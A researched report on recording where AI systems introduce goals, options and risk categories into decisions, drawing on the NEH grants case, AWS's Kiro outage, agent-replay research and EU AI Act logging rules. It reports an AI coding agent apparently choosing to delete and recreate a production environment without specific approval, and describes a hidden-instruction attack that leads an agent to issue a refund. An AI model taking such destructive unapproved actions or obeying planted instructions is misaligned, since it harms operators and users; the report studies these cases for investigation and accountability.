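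The surviving prompt may not have produced all of the answers. In ACLS's version, its last sentence told ChatGPT to avoid the phrases "this initiative" and "this description", yet both occur in answers that McMahon quotes from the same spreadsheet. Either ChatGPT failed to follow the instruction, or Fox may have added it after seeing some answers. The ruling also does not identify the version of ChatGPT or say whether Fox entered the descriptions in one long conversation, where earlier answers could have influenced later ones. It does not say how many of the 1,057 labelled grants staff had flagged and how many only ChatGPT had flagged.

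McDonald, Fox and Cavanaugh all used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically, and some of their messages are permanently lost. Fox testified that people used it to coordinate where they were, and that the real work went through email and office phones. McMahon criticised the failure to keep the messages but imposed no penalty, because the plaintiffs had won without them and had not proved that anyone meant to destroy evidence. The deleted messages may have shown who first suggested asking ChatGPT, or who chose the words "relate at all", but the plaintiffs didn't need to prove either to win.

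Fox happened to leave the prompt in a working file, though he may have had a duty to keep it. He left no note of what he meant by DEI. If he had written a definition before using ChatGPT, the court could have compared it with the 1,162 answers and seen where they went beyond it. That is a good reason for a decision log to include a field for a category's definition.

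## What do investigators need from an AI agent's records?

In Birmingham and at NEH, people used a chatbot's output to make a decision, but an AI agent can act on an option before anyone has written it down. That may have happened in mid-December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, went down for about 13 hours in part of mainland China. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to the system. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026) cites anonymous employees who said the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the software setup it was working on.

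Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI. An engineer was using a role (a set of permissions) that allowed more than expected. A spokesperson told The Stack that this was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

### Two accounts of one outage

Both accounts can be true, because the employees were describing where the option came from and Amazon was describing the permission to carry it out. With a narrower role, Kiro might have proposed the same deletion but been unable to carry it out. If it had proposed a small repair instead, probably nobody would have noticed how broad its role was.

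Amazon also argued that the same problem could occur with any developer tool or with manual action. This is true of the permissions, but it doesn't show whether an engineer working alone would have thought of deleting the environment. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted it.

It is also unclear whether anyone adopted the option. By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts, though users can change which actions it may take. Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* quotes employees as saying that Amazon gives its AI tools the same permissions as the person operating them, and that the engineers had not needed the usual second approval. One source in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* said the engineers let the agent resolve the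 issue "without intervention". If so, the engineers had accepted in advance whatever Kiro might do, and nobody accepted the deletion specifically.

The missing evidence is the instruction Kiro received and any exchange before it acted. If the engineer typed "fix the error in the cost reports", the choice of method was left to Kiro, whereas "rebuild it from scratch if you have to" would mean the engineer introduced the option of rebuilding and Kiro only selected it. The exchange might also show whether Kiro mentioned a smaller repair or warned of a long interruption. AWS wrote an internal report on the outage but, according to TechRadar, never published it.

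Without those records, outsiders have to choose between the two accounts or repeat both. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of AI failures, and the description in its entry *Incident 1442* (2026) gives both the employees' version and Amazon's denial. The entry also favors one account, because an automatic classifier has put "AI" in the field for the main cause.

### Sorting the causes of an agent's failure

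*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a way to investigate such events that can accommodate both accounts. It borrows from aviation, where investigators trace an accident from the crew's mistake back to working conditions, supervision and company policy. The framework divides causes into three types.

| Type of cause | What it covers | Records that help most | What to look for in the Kiro outage |
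|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the code connecting the model to its tools | System documentation, change logs, standing instructions and logs of the connecting code | Anything that made Kiro favour rebuilding over repair |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available | The user's instructions, material the agent read, and details of tools and permissions | The engineer's request and the overly broad role |
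| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice or understand something, to choose well or to carry out an action properly | The model's reasoning, responses and actions | Whether Kiro considered a smaller repair |

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" only for visible flaws in what an agent does, and don't assume that the agent thinks as people do. A model's written reasoning can help investigate all three types of cause, but the researchers warn that it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

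They advise developers to keep the complete inputs and outputs of the model and other components, along with times and anonymised user and session identifiers. Developers should also keep the exact model version, a log of changes between versions, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. A published incident report can leave out sensitive material, as long as investigators can request it.

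Ezell and colleagues suggest a default storage period that a company can extend for an investigation, and longer storage where agents do risky work, such as making purchases from a user's account. When they wrote, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and kept nothing for some customers under agreements with them. A 30-day log of the Kiro session would have expired about a month before the newspaper story, unless somebody had saved it.

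Goals can come under any of the three types. Training may reinforce the wrong goal, a user may give vague or conflicting instructions, and an agent may put its goals in the wrong order. Options belong mainly under decision-making errors, which include pursuing an unworkable course of action and considering too few alternatives. Risk categories are not listed separately, and the closest item is using poor criteria to choose between options.

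The framework is for working out why an agent fell short of an intended task. It does not cover who introduced a goal or an option, or whether a person accepted it. A person's mistake can appear only indirectly, for example as a vague request or an excessive permission. The framework also applies only after an incident, or once someone has noticed a hazard. Investigators might not examine the water utility's briefing, which had no flood heading, until the new station flooded, years after the assistant's logs had gone.

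### The whole path to an incident

A single instruction and answer seldom explain what an agent did over dozens of steps. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) therefore propose describing an incident as a trajectory, meaning the sequence of messages, reasoning, tool calls and changes to memory that led to it. They collected the views of 23 experts on attacks against AI agents, but say their way of describing an agent could also apply to incidents that an agent causes by itself.

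Several of their fields would help in investigating the Kiro outage. A report would give both the autonomy that the design allowed and the autonomy the agent had at the time. For Kiro, this would separate the default of asking first from what the engineer's settings permitted that day. The report would also distinguish the tools available to the agent from the tools it used, and identify whose permissions the agent was using.

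Another field would record the chain of delegation back to the person or agent who started the task. This comes close to recording who supplied an option, but an engineer can start a task and the agent can introduce the option later.

The hardest part to preserve is the context, which is all the text available to the model when it chose a step. It may exist only while the agent is running. Saving it at every step takes a lot of storage and can capture personal data or trade secrets. Pustozerova and colleagues leave open how much activity before and after an incident to keep. They also want logs that resist tampering, since an attacker who controls an agent might use it to alter the logs. Even an intact log can be hard to interpret. If an entry records only that a user clicked on a certain part of a page, an investigator may not be able to tell whether the user pressed "approve".

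Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) add in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that investigators need the organisation's context, including its approval routes, its safeguards and the risks it assumed. They note that a company deploying a system may be unable to monitor the context its users supply, and that agents' memory systems may not support tracing.

Documents written after an incident can lose information too. Fortune (2026) reported in March that internal Amazon documents about a series of outages had originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor. CNBC had reported that someone deleted this reference before a meeting. Amazon maintains that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that the cause of that incident was unrelated to AI, so the deletion may have been a correction. To find out, an investigator would need the earlier version and the reason for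 the change.

### Running the agent again

With a good enough record, an investigator can put an agent back in the same position and change one thing, which is impossible with a person. Suppose the engineer had told Kiro to "start from a clean setup". The investigator could remove those words, run the agent repeatedly on a copy of the system, and count how often it still proposed deletion.

Investigators can estimate how much the engineer's phrase contributed by taking the share of runs that propose deletion with the phrase included and subtracting the share that propose it without the phrase. For example, if deletion appeared in 40 of 50 runs with the phrase and 4 of 50 without it, the difference of 72 percentage points would suggest that the phrase largely prompted the option. If the counts were 40 and 38, they would suggest that Kiro tended to propose deletion anyway. Neither result would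 change where the option came from in the original run.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents software for this kind of test. It restores the information the agent had at a chosen step. The investigator can then have the model choose again, force a different action, change a tool's result, edit the earlier messages or substitute another model. The software runs the agent many times from that point and compares the outcomes.

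In Shah's example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides on the refund, issues it and writes a confirmation. Searching the log for the refund command would find the step where the agent issued the refund, one step after it made the decision. Searching for Kiro's delete command could mislead an investigator in the same way.

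Choosing again at an early step changes everything after it, so a harmless early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which a new choice still clearly changes the outcome. This worked on small artificial problems where Shah had set the answer in advance. The demonstrations used simulated tools, because repeating a real refund or deletion would have real effects.

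Investigators have to compare many runs because companies that host models often cannot guarantee the same output twice, even with the randomness setting at zero. Those runs can quickly diverge. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers removed the action a web-browsing agent had chosen and ran the agent again. At the next step, the agent chose the same action as in the original run only 28% of the time. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) avoids much of this divergence by holding the earlier steps fixed, editing only what the model sees at one decision, and comparing repeated answers at that point.

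A stricter method keeps the chance factors the same and changes only the instruction. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the program then uses random numbers to pick one. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, save those numbers and reuse them with the new instruction. They also estimate the chance conditions in the agent's surroundings and reproduce them in a simulator. In 100 tests on a simulated mobile network, their average error in predicting data speeds was about half that of an ordinary rerun. An office using a commercial chatbot will seldom have the random numbers, and is even less likely to have a simulator of its own business.

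The rerun also needs the original model. If the provider has replaced it, the rerun shows only what the new model would propose. The documents, tools and permissions have to match as well, which in the Kiro case would require a copy of the environment as it was before the outage.

Investigators cannot rerun the engineer's decision under the original conditions, because the engineer has lived through the 13-hour outage and knows how the deletion turned out. If asked what they would have suggested without Kiro, the engineer would have to guess and to remember where each idea came from. Investigators can partly make up for this by giving the original problem to other engineers who have not heard about the incident. If most of them propose deletion, it was an obvious option, though that would not establish that this engineer had thought of it.

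### Asking a model to find the decisive step

Reading long agent logs is slow, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a test called Who&When, built from 184 failures in 127 systems where several agents share a task. The model has to find the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the answers and were unsure about 15–30% of their first labels. The best automated results were 53.5% accuracy in identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% in identifying the step where the error occurred.

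Some of that difficulty arose because the logs contained the agents' outputs but left out much of what the agents had received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that nobody could reliably find the cause from such logs in at least 21% of the Who&When cases. They assembled 220 new failures with complete records and tested how often a judging program could identify the step that caused the failure. Its accuracy was 17% without the inputs and the system's description, 30% with them, and 33% when it could also rerun parts of the task. For organisations deciding what to store, saving what the agent read appears to matter more than being able to rerun the task.

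Newer models do much better on the original test. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested five commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models found the right step in 43–52% of short logs, which average nine steps, and in 25–39% of long ones, which average 29. These percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short and 28 long logs, so one long log changes the result by almost four percentage points. In smaller open models, Zheng and colleagues also found internal signals that identified the right step more often than the models' written answers did. Better methods may therefore find the right step more often with the same models.

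Finding the approximate step in a log could still save investigators much of the reading. *DeFA* (2026) reports that a method reading the log one step at a time found the exact step in only 22–27% of cases, depending on the model, but came within three steps in about 60%.

A newer test, Who&When Pro, avoids some of the experts' doubts about the right answer. According to *ReCast* (2026), the test's creators inserted a known error into successful runs and kept the 12,326 cases that then failed. But inserted errors may be easier to recognise than natural ones, and *DeFA* notes that some cases still have more than one acceptable answer.

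Researchers also disagree about which step to blame. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest decisive error, while Chen and colleagues choose the point at which failure became inevitable. Chen and colleagues therefore blame a later component if its job was to catch a mistake and it missed it. In the Kiro outage, the choice to delete would probably be to blame under the first rule, while a missing approval could be to blame under the second. The employees and Amazon disagreed in much the same way, and a more accurate model would not settle their disagreement.

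All these tests involve finding errors in tasks with a known right answer. But an agent can supply an option without making a mistake, and a missing risk category may leave no faulty step to find. A high score on Who&When would therefore be weak evidence that a model can tell who framed a decision.

### Questions for people and logs

An investigator should save the logs first, because they may expire, and then ask people for their own accounts before showing them the logs. The questions below trace an option from its first appearance to its effects. Most also apply to a goal or a risk category.

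1. Which records still exist, including the model version, the permissions and earlier drafts of any incident report, and who can stop their deletion?
2. What exactly did the person ask the agent to do, and what other instructions or documents could the agent read?
3. Where does the option first appear in the log, and did anyone suggest it earlier in a meeting, call or message?
4. Which alternatives did the agent or the people involved raise, and why did they drop them?
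5. Who accepted the option, and did they see it before it took effect? If nobody did, which permission let the agent proceed?
6. How often does the same version of the agent propose the option when the investigator removes the instruction that seems to have prompted it?
7. What do colleagues who know nothing of the incident propose when they receive the same problem?

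## What does the law require organisations to keep?

Investigators can use only the records that still exist, and the law partly determines which records an organisation keeps. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers AI logs. It is a useful test of whether rules written for AI would preserve a record of where a framing came from, although it did not govern the police in Birmingham or the officials at NEH. Public-records law and court disclosure apply to many more organisations, but neither was designed for chatbots.

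### What the AI Act covers, and from when

The Act's logging rules apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is used in an area such as hiring, policing or water supply (Annex III), or because it is part of a regulated product such as a medical device (Annex I). In water supply, the system must also be a safety component. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, clarified that a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A tool meant only to assist users does not serve a safety purpose, so the logging rules probably do not apply to the assistant that drafted the pumping station briefing.

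Some systems in Annex III areas that only perform a "preparatory task" to an assessment are also exempt. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the European Commission interprets this exemption narrowly in its draft guidelines. The exemption is still a poor fit for problem framing, because people often settle the options and risk categories during preparation.

The Commission publishes the amended Act article by article, including *Article 12* on logs, *Article 14* on human oversight, *Article 26* on deployers' duties and *Article 73* on serious incidents. A provider develops a system or sells it under its own name, and a deployer uses it at work.

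| Provision | Who has the duty | What it requires | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider | A system that can record events automatically | The system's lifetime |
| Article 14 | Mainly the provider | People able to understand, override and stop the system | None for keeping records |
| Article 19 | Provider | Keeping the automatic logs it controls | At least six months |
| Article 26 | Deployer | Keeping the automatic logs it controls, monitoring the system and reporting incidents | At least six months for logs |
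| Article 73 | Provider | Reporting and investigating serious incidents | A report within 15 days, 10 after a death, or 2 after a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

The six months are a minimum, and the period must suit the system's purpose. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change it.

Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Because the technical standards were late, the amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. A system on the market before its date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. If a provider sells a single unit before that date, later units of the same model are exempt too. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

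Readers of the Act disagree about when incident reporting starts. *Article 73*, from the unofficial guide artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives 2 August 2026. The wording in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the article on dates, supports this because it delays only parts of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. But *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives 2027 and 2028. That looks like the better reading for most private systems, because the rules that define "high-risk" also start late and the exemption for older systems covers the whole Act, not just Chapter III.

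### Would the log show who introduced a risk category?

Suppose the utility later installs a system that watches for dangerous changes in water pressure and also drafts risk assessments. The system would probably be high-risk, because a failure could endanger people's health. In one draft, it adds a heading for backflow, which is dirty water flowing back into the mains. A log could comply with the Act and still not show that the system added this heading.

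Article 12(1) requires the automatic recording of "events", which the Act does not define. An entry stating that the system produced a risk assessment at 14:05 records an event without containing the word "backflow".

The second paragraph narrows this to events relevant for three purposes: spotting risks or substantial modifications, monitoring by the provider after the sale, and monitoring by the deployer. A regulator could reasonably conclude that the provider must save the assessments themselves, because a system that leaves out hazards may put people in danger, and the provider can hardly detect this without seeing what the system wrote. But saved outputs alone would not show where the heading came from. Backflow would also appear in the output if an engineer had asked for it, so the log would need to include the engineer's request.

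Only the third paragraph lists minimum fields, and it applies only to remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. These logs must contain the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The last field comes close to recording adoption, because it links a named person to the acceptance of an output. The appliedAI Institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record for other systems. Pustozerova and colleagues add that it prescribes no fields for an agent's tool calls, memory changes or delegation of tasks.

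Article 14 would help the engineer reject the heading, but would not require a record of the rejection. It requires that the people overseeing a system can disregard or reverse its output, and that the provider enables them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Neither duty includes writing down what they accepted. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds the focus on providers too narrow, because a system's design and the conditions of its use also cause over-reliance. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, evidence of oversight in practice means a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. Such a record would not cover a backflow heading that looks sensible.

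Articles 19 and 26 require organisations to keep only what their automatic logs already contain. They do not cover the engineer's later edits, the minutes or the phone calls. They also apply only to logs under the organisation's control. If the supplier hosts the system, the utility may control very little of the log.

A provider could choose to save every request and output. That log would often show when backflow first came up in the system, but not whether a colleague had already mentioned it elsewhere.

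### Duties after something goes wrong

The Act defines a serious incident as one that involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues point out that this definition leaves out near misses. If an engineer noticed the missing heading before anyone came to harm, the utility would not have to report it under Article 73.

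The provider must investigate any incident and, before telling the authorities, may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule would help keep the original version available for reruns, but it does not protect the conversation that led to the decision. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on incident reports by August 2025. The Commission published a draft with a reporting template that September, and Latvijas Banka still lists it as a draft.

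The 2026 amendments also let the AI Office, part of the Commission, order an operator to keep all data and documents the office considers necessary for checking compliance. This is the closest the Act comes to a legal hold, an instruction to stop deleting data. The power covers systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. The first group excludes safety components in critical infrastructure, so national authorities would normally oversee the backflow system. The power also doesn't cover a separate company or police force that only uses such a system.

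### When a prompt is a public record

Britain's Freedom of Information Act covers information "recorded in any form" that a public authority holds, which is broad enough to include an AI prompt and its answer. In March 2025 New Scientist used the Act to obtain the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. His department refused the first request because the history mixed personal and official use, then granted one limited to official use. Kyle had asked why small and medium-sized British businesses were slow to adopt AI, and ChatGPT replied with a ten-point list of obstacles.

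That release shows unusually clearly where the ideas came from, because the question contains none of the ten headings. It does not show whether Kyle adopted any of them. A reader would have to compare the list with later policy papers to look for an influence. His department said that the tool did not replace advice from officials.

Using a personal account would not necessarily keep such a chat private. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates freedom of information in Britain, advises that official information in private email and messaging accounts can fall under the law if staff hold it on the authority's behalf. The same reasoning should apply to a private chatbot account. The law gives access to what an authority holds when the request arrives, and does not by itself require anyone to save every chat until then, but deliberately destroying information to defeat a request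 is a crime.

Drafts are harder to classify. Under the US National Archives' regulation on working files, federal agencies must keep a draft or rough note as a record if staff made it available to colleagues for official purposes and it contains unique information that helps explain how the agency reached its decision. A chat in which an AI system proposed a new risk category could easily meet the second condition, but it would fail the first if the official never showed it to a colleague. The agency would then keep the circulated draft, which would include the new category but not show where it came from. An agency can avoid this by saving the chat with the draft, and the broader definition of a federal record may sometimes require it to.

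### When a chat is evidence in court

Courts can demand far more information than people can get through freedom of information requests, and they can demand it from private companies. The prompt in the humanities grants case became public through court proceedings. In US federal courts, a party must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic information, including prompts, once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit.

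Two rulings in February 2026 dealt with whether chats with AI are confidential. In New York, Judge Jed Rakoff held that prosecutors could use documents that a fraud defendant had produced with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, while preparing his defence. Claude is not a lawyer, and the defendant's own lawyers had not told him to use it. A Michigan court refused to make a woman who was representing herself hand over her ChatGPT material, because it was her own preparation for the case. Both disputes were about chats connected with a legal case, but the utility's staff wrote theirs for an ordinary briefing, so they would have little ground for either kind of protection.

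### The case against keeping everything

Prompts often contain other people's information, such as the customer's complaint in the pumping station's maintenance reports. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, allows organisations to keep personal data only as long as they need it. The German data protection blog datenschutz notizen treats the AI Act's six months as a legal baseline for retention schedules, but it applies only to high-risk systems. The utility would need its own reason to keep chats with an ordinary writing assistant. Removing names gives only partial protection, since Sidhu and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes re-identify people in such data.

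Large holds also affect people who have nothing to do with a dispute. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had deleted themselves. The general duty to save new chats lasted until late September. A utility could limit a hold to the people and documents involved in one decision more easily than a company with hundreds of millions of users could.

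Companies also worry about trade secrets. Pustozerova and colleagues describe an attacker who causes an incident so that the victim's report will reveal confidential information. Like Ezell and colleagues, they would let public reports omit sensitive material, which would address much of the worry about confidentiality but not the cost of storage.

The fear of exposure may be the most serious objection, because it can make the records worse. An engineer who expects a lawyer to read her chats may stop asking the assistant naive questions, or may ask them on her own phone. Pustozerova and colleagues point to European aviation, where the law makes reporting compulsory but also requires names to be removed and protects the people who report from punishment. A decision log could similarly record "engineer" instead of a name. This would suit a team that wants to find gaps in its list of risks,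 but not an inquiry into who was responsible.

A common compromise is to delete chats after a short period unless someone orders a hold. The period has to be long enough for people to notice a problem. The West Midlands report with the false West Ham match is dated 24 October 2025, so a 30-day rule would have deleted the Copilot query behind the match by 23 November, eight days before MPs first asked about it. A hold on 31 October, when the home secretary ordered the inspection, would probably have saved the query. At NEH, Fox questioned ChatGPT in March 2025. Six months' retention would have kept that session until September, and the case was before the judge by July.

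Neither period would be long enough for the pumping station. Before the chat expires, the utility would have to copy into its permanent decision record the few lines that show where each goal, option and risk heading came from.

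## What should a decision log record?

Those few lines need a common format so that every team copies the same kind of information and people can compare the results. No widely used format covers the origin of goals, options and risk categories, but planners, programmers and web engineers have each built part of one, and a decision log can reuse most of their work.

### Parts that already exist

The oldest part is the issue-based information system, or IBIS, which Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed in 1970 for planning problems where people disagree about what the problem is. An issue is a question, a position is a possible answer, and an argument supports or opposes a position. For the water utility, the issue would be what to do about the failing pumps. "Refurbish them" would be a position, and "the casings are cracked" would be an argument against it. That argument could raise another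 issue, such as whether anyone has inspected the casings.

IBIS keeps rejected positions and the arguments against them, which most briefings leave out. A board member reading an IBIS record could see whether anyone had considered mending the leaks downstream. But IBIS has no separate entry for a goal or a risk category, so a goal must be entered as an argument or as the answer to another issue. It also doesn't require a name beside a position. Software versions usually add the name of whoever typed the entry, who may only have been taking notes.

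Programmers use the architecture decision record, a page or two about one choice in the design of a piece of software. Michael Nygard's 2011 template has a title, the context, the decision, its status and its consequences. Teams usually keep these records next to their code. When they change their minds, they write a new record and mark the old one "superseded". The status line is worth copying because it separates a proposal from something the team has accepted. Nygard's template has no section for the options a team turned down. MADR, a popular later template, includes one, as well as a line for the people who made the decision. Neither template has a line for who suggested each option.

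The W3C's PROV model is better at links between versions. It connects agents, in the W3C's sense of whoever or whatever bears responsibility, with entities and activities. An entity is a thing with a history, such as a file or a risk heading, and an activity happens over time and uses or produces entities. The history of one heading in the utility's briefing might look like this, with PROV's relations in italics:

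- "Water quality during the works" *was generated by* an editing session on 5 March.
- The session *was associated with* the engineer and *used* the assistant's second draft.
- The heading *was derived from* "contamination", a heading in that draft.
- "Contamination" *was attributed to* the assistant, which *acted on behalf of* the asset manager.

A program can start from the finished briefing and follow these links back to the assistant. But PROV is so general that "attributed to" could mean that the engineer thought of the heading, phrased it or merely typed it. Users can add their own roles, but PROV does not supply a list. It also has no way to mark an option as rejected.

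Car's *Decision Provenance ontology (DecPROV)* adds terms for decisions to PROV. (In computing, an ontology is a fixed vocabulary of things and the links between them.) A Question leads to an Answer through an activity called OptionSelection, and a Requirement limits what the selection can produce. The utility's limit of six hours of interruptions a year would be a Requirement. Car took these terms from an earlier W3C group's work on decisions and added the agent, so the record can include who decided.

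DecPROV can record only decisions that people have already made, because PROV describes the past. That suits an investigator, but a team should start its log while the options are still under discussion, when people remember who suggested them. DecPROV defines only one role, "decision maker", and has no term for a risk category or for the person who proposed an option.

### Whose position, whose words

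Software engineers encountered the problem of unrecorded roles in the 1990s. They often need to ask someone what a requirement (a statement of what a new system must do) means or whether they can change it. Gotel and Finkelstein's *Contribution structures* (1995) linked the persistent difficulty of tracing requirements to a lack of information about the people behind them. It proposed recording each person's contribution to a requirement and the capacity in which they made it.

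Gotel and Finkelstein adapted the capacities from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who pointed out in *Forms of Talk* (1981) that the word "speaker" covers several roles. The principal is the person whose position the words express, the author chooses the words, and the animator says them aloud. If a press officer reads out a minister's statement that a civil servant drafted, the minister is the principal, the civil servant the author and the press officer the animator. Requirements are written, so Gotel and Finkelstein replaced the animator with a "documentor", who writes the requirement down.

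Knowing which roles a person held helps an engineer decide whom to ask about a requirement. Someone who was principal, author and documentor can probably explain the requirement and agree to change it, while someone who was only the documentor may not understand it. Gotel and Finkelstein (1997) tried the method on an industrial project and reported in *Extended requirements traceability* that it could be used to answer previously unanswerable questions about the human source of requirements.

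The roles apply fairly well to AI. In the humanities grants case, ChatGPT was the author of the explanations in the "DEI Rationale" column, and Fox, who copied them word for word, was the documentor. The principal is harder to identify, because DOGE staff wrote the termination notices in McDonald's name.

An AI system can be an author or a documentor, but a log should not list it as a principal. A principal has to stand behind the position, and the utility cannot hold its AI assistant to one. A goal, option or risk category supplied by the assistant therefore has a principal only if someone adopts it.

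Gotel and Finkelstein's roles do not include the person who first had the idea. This may not matter much with human contributors, since the principal often had the idea or can say who did. But when the assistant suggests contamination as a risk and the operations director accepts it, she becomes its principal although she didn't think of it, and the engineer who rephrased it becomes its author. The assistant would not appear in that record. A decision log therefore needs a separate field for whoever introduced an element.

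### Ten fields for each element

The fields below combine these parts. The last column is the entry for one risk heading in the pumping station briefing.

| Field | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The element as it stands in the current draft | "Water quality during the works" |
| Type | Goal, option or risk category | Risk category |
| Definition | What the element covers and leaves out | Harmful or discoloured tap water while contractors are on site, but not pollution of the river |
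| Introduced by | The person or AI system that first brought it into this decision | AI assistant, with its version |
| Worded by | Whoever chose the current words | Engineer |
| Adopted by | The person with authority who accepted it, or who rejected it and why | Operations director |
| Derived from | The earlier element or document it developed from | "Contamination", in the assistant's second draft |
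| Evidence | A link to the saved lines that support the entry | Four lines of the chat and the customer's complaint |
| Confidence | How sure the person filling in the log is about the attribution, and why | High, because the chat is complete and no earlier note mentions contamination |
| Time | When someone introduced it, and when someone adopted it | 4 March and 12 March |

Staff should write the definition before anyone applies the category, which Fox never did for "DEI".

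The log should also allow "joint" and "unknown" as answers. Anyone who enters "joint" should have to record what each party supplied, or people will use it for everything they wrote with an AI system open. "Unknown" means that somebody looked and couldn't tell, whereas a blank may mean that nobody looked. If the form accepts only a name, people will guess, and later readers won't be able to tell the guesses from the facts.

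Here are six entries from the pumping station's log. They leave out the definitions, and also the third risk heading, cost overrun.

| Element | Introduced by | Worded by | Adopted by | Derived from | Evidence and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: keep interruptions under six hours a year at the lowest cost over thirty years | Joint: the asset manager wanted fewer interruptions at low cost, and the assistant added both numbers | Assistant | Board, 19 March | The manager's first message | Chat of 3 March; high |
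| Option: refurbish the pumps | Engineer | Assistant | Operations director, 12 March | Nothing earlier | Email of 2 March, before anyone used the assistant; high |
| Option: build a new station on the same site | Unknown | Assistant | Operations director, 12 March | Unknown | The manager's undated notes and the assistant's first reply both contain it |
| Option: lay a pipe from a neighbouring station and close the old one | Engineer | Engineer | Operations director, 12 March | The assistant's suggestion of a backup pipe | Chat of 4 March and an edit of 6 March; medium, as she may have had the idea before |
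| Risk: supply interruption | Asset manager | Unknown author of the company's risk template | Operations director, 12 March | The template | Copy of the template; high |
| Risk: water quality during the works | Assistant | Engineer | Operations director, 12 March | "Contamination" | Chat of 4 March; high |

A reader going by wording alone would credit the assistant with three of the six elements. But the assistant introduced only one element by itself and part of another, and the engineer had reworded the one it introduced by itself.

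The fourth row needs the most judgement. The assistant suggested a pipe as a backup, and the engineer turned this into a plan to close the station. She introduced the option in its present form, but she might not have thought of it without the suggestion. The log can name her under "introduced by" and the assistant's suggestion under "derived from", so nobody has to decide who deserves more credit.

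The log also needs a seventh entry, for an option that never reached the board. On 3 March the assistant's first reply suggested mending the leaks downstream. The asset manager deleted the suggestion two days later because another department pays for pipe repairs. Under "adopted by", the entry would read "nobody; removed by the asset manager, separate budget". The operations director could then see that someone without the authority to reject an option had removed it, mainly because of how the utility divides its budget.

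The log would have no entry for flooding, because nobody raised it. But if staff record rejected elements faithfully, an investigator who finds no entry can infer that flooding was never raised, rather than raised and then removed.

### Labels in health records

HL7, which sets standards for health data, has developed a way to mark records that AI has influenced. Its *AI Transparency on FHIR* applies to FHIR, a format that hospitals and clinics use to exchange data. When AI has produced or changed any part of an item, such as a lab result or a care plan, the software must attach a code meaning "Artificial Intelligence asserted". It may also mark those parts individually, such as the diagnosis within a report. An optional record can identify the AI system, its prompt, the other data it received and any person who checked the result.

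*Agents on FHIR* (2026), the software company Health Samurai's account of a meeting with the guide's editors on 6 August, describes whether to require the label as the biggest open question. John Moehrke, one of the editors, argued that without a label, software would always have to search for a provenance record to find out whether AI was involved. HL7 has since made the label mandatory. The guide's working version is numbered 1.0.0 and has "trial use" status, but HL7 still marks it as not an authorised publication.

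Two German medical practices with about ten doctors between them already use the format. Their software turns a doctor's dictation into text, replaces identifying details, and has a language model suggest entries for the patient's record. The doctor approves the entries, and the software saves them with their provenance. Malte Sussdorff, who built the software, told the meeting that connecting the format to it took about an hour with an AI agent's help, followed by a day of implementation. He is adding a clickable "AI assisted" tag beside each affected entry to show doctors the details.

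The basic label would be of little use to the water utility because it does not show how much the AI contributed or whether anyone reviewed the result. HL7 also defines AI broadly enough to include any computer logic that might affect confidence in the data, so nearly every document in an office could get the label. A label on the whole briefing would not identify the affected sentences, just as a note at the top of the West Midlands report would not have.

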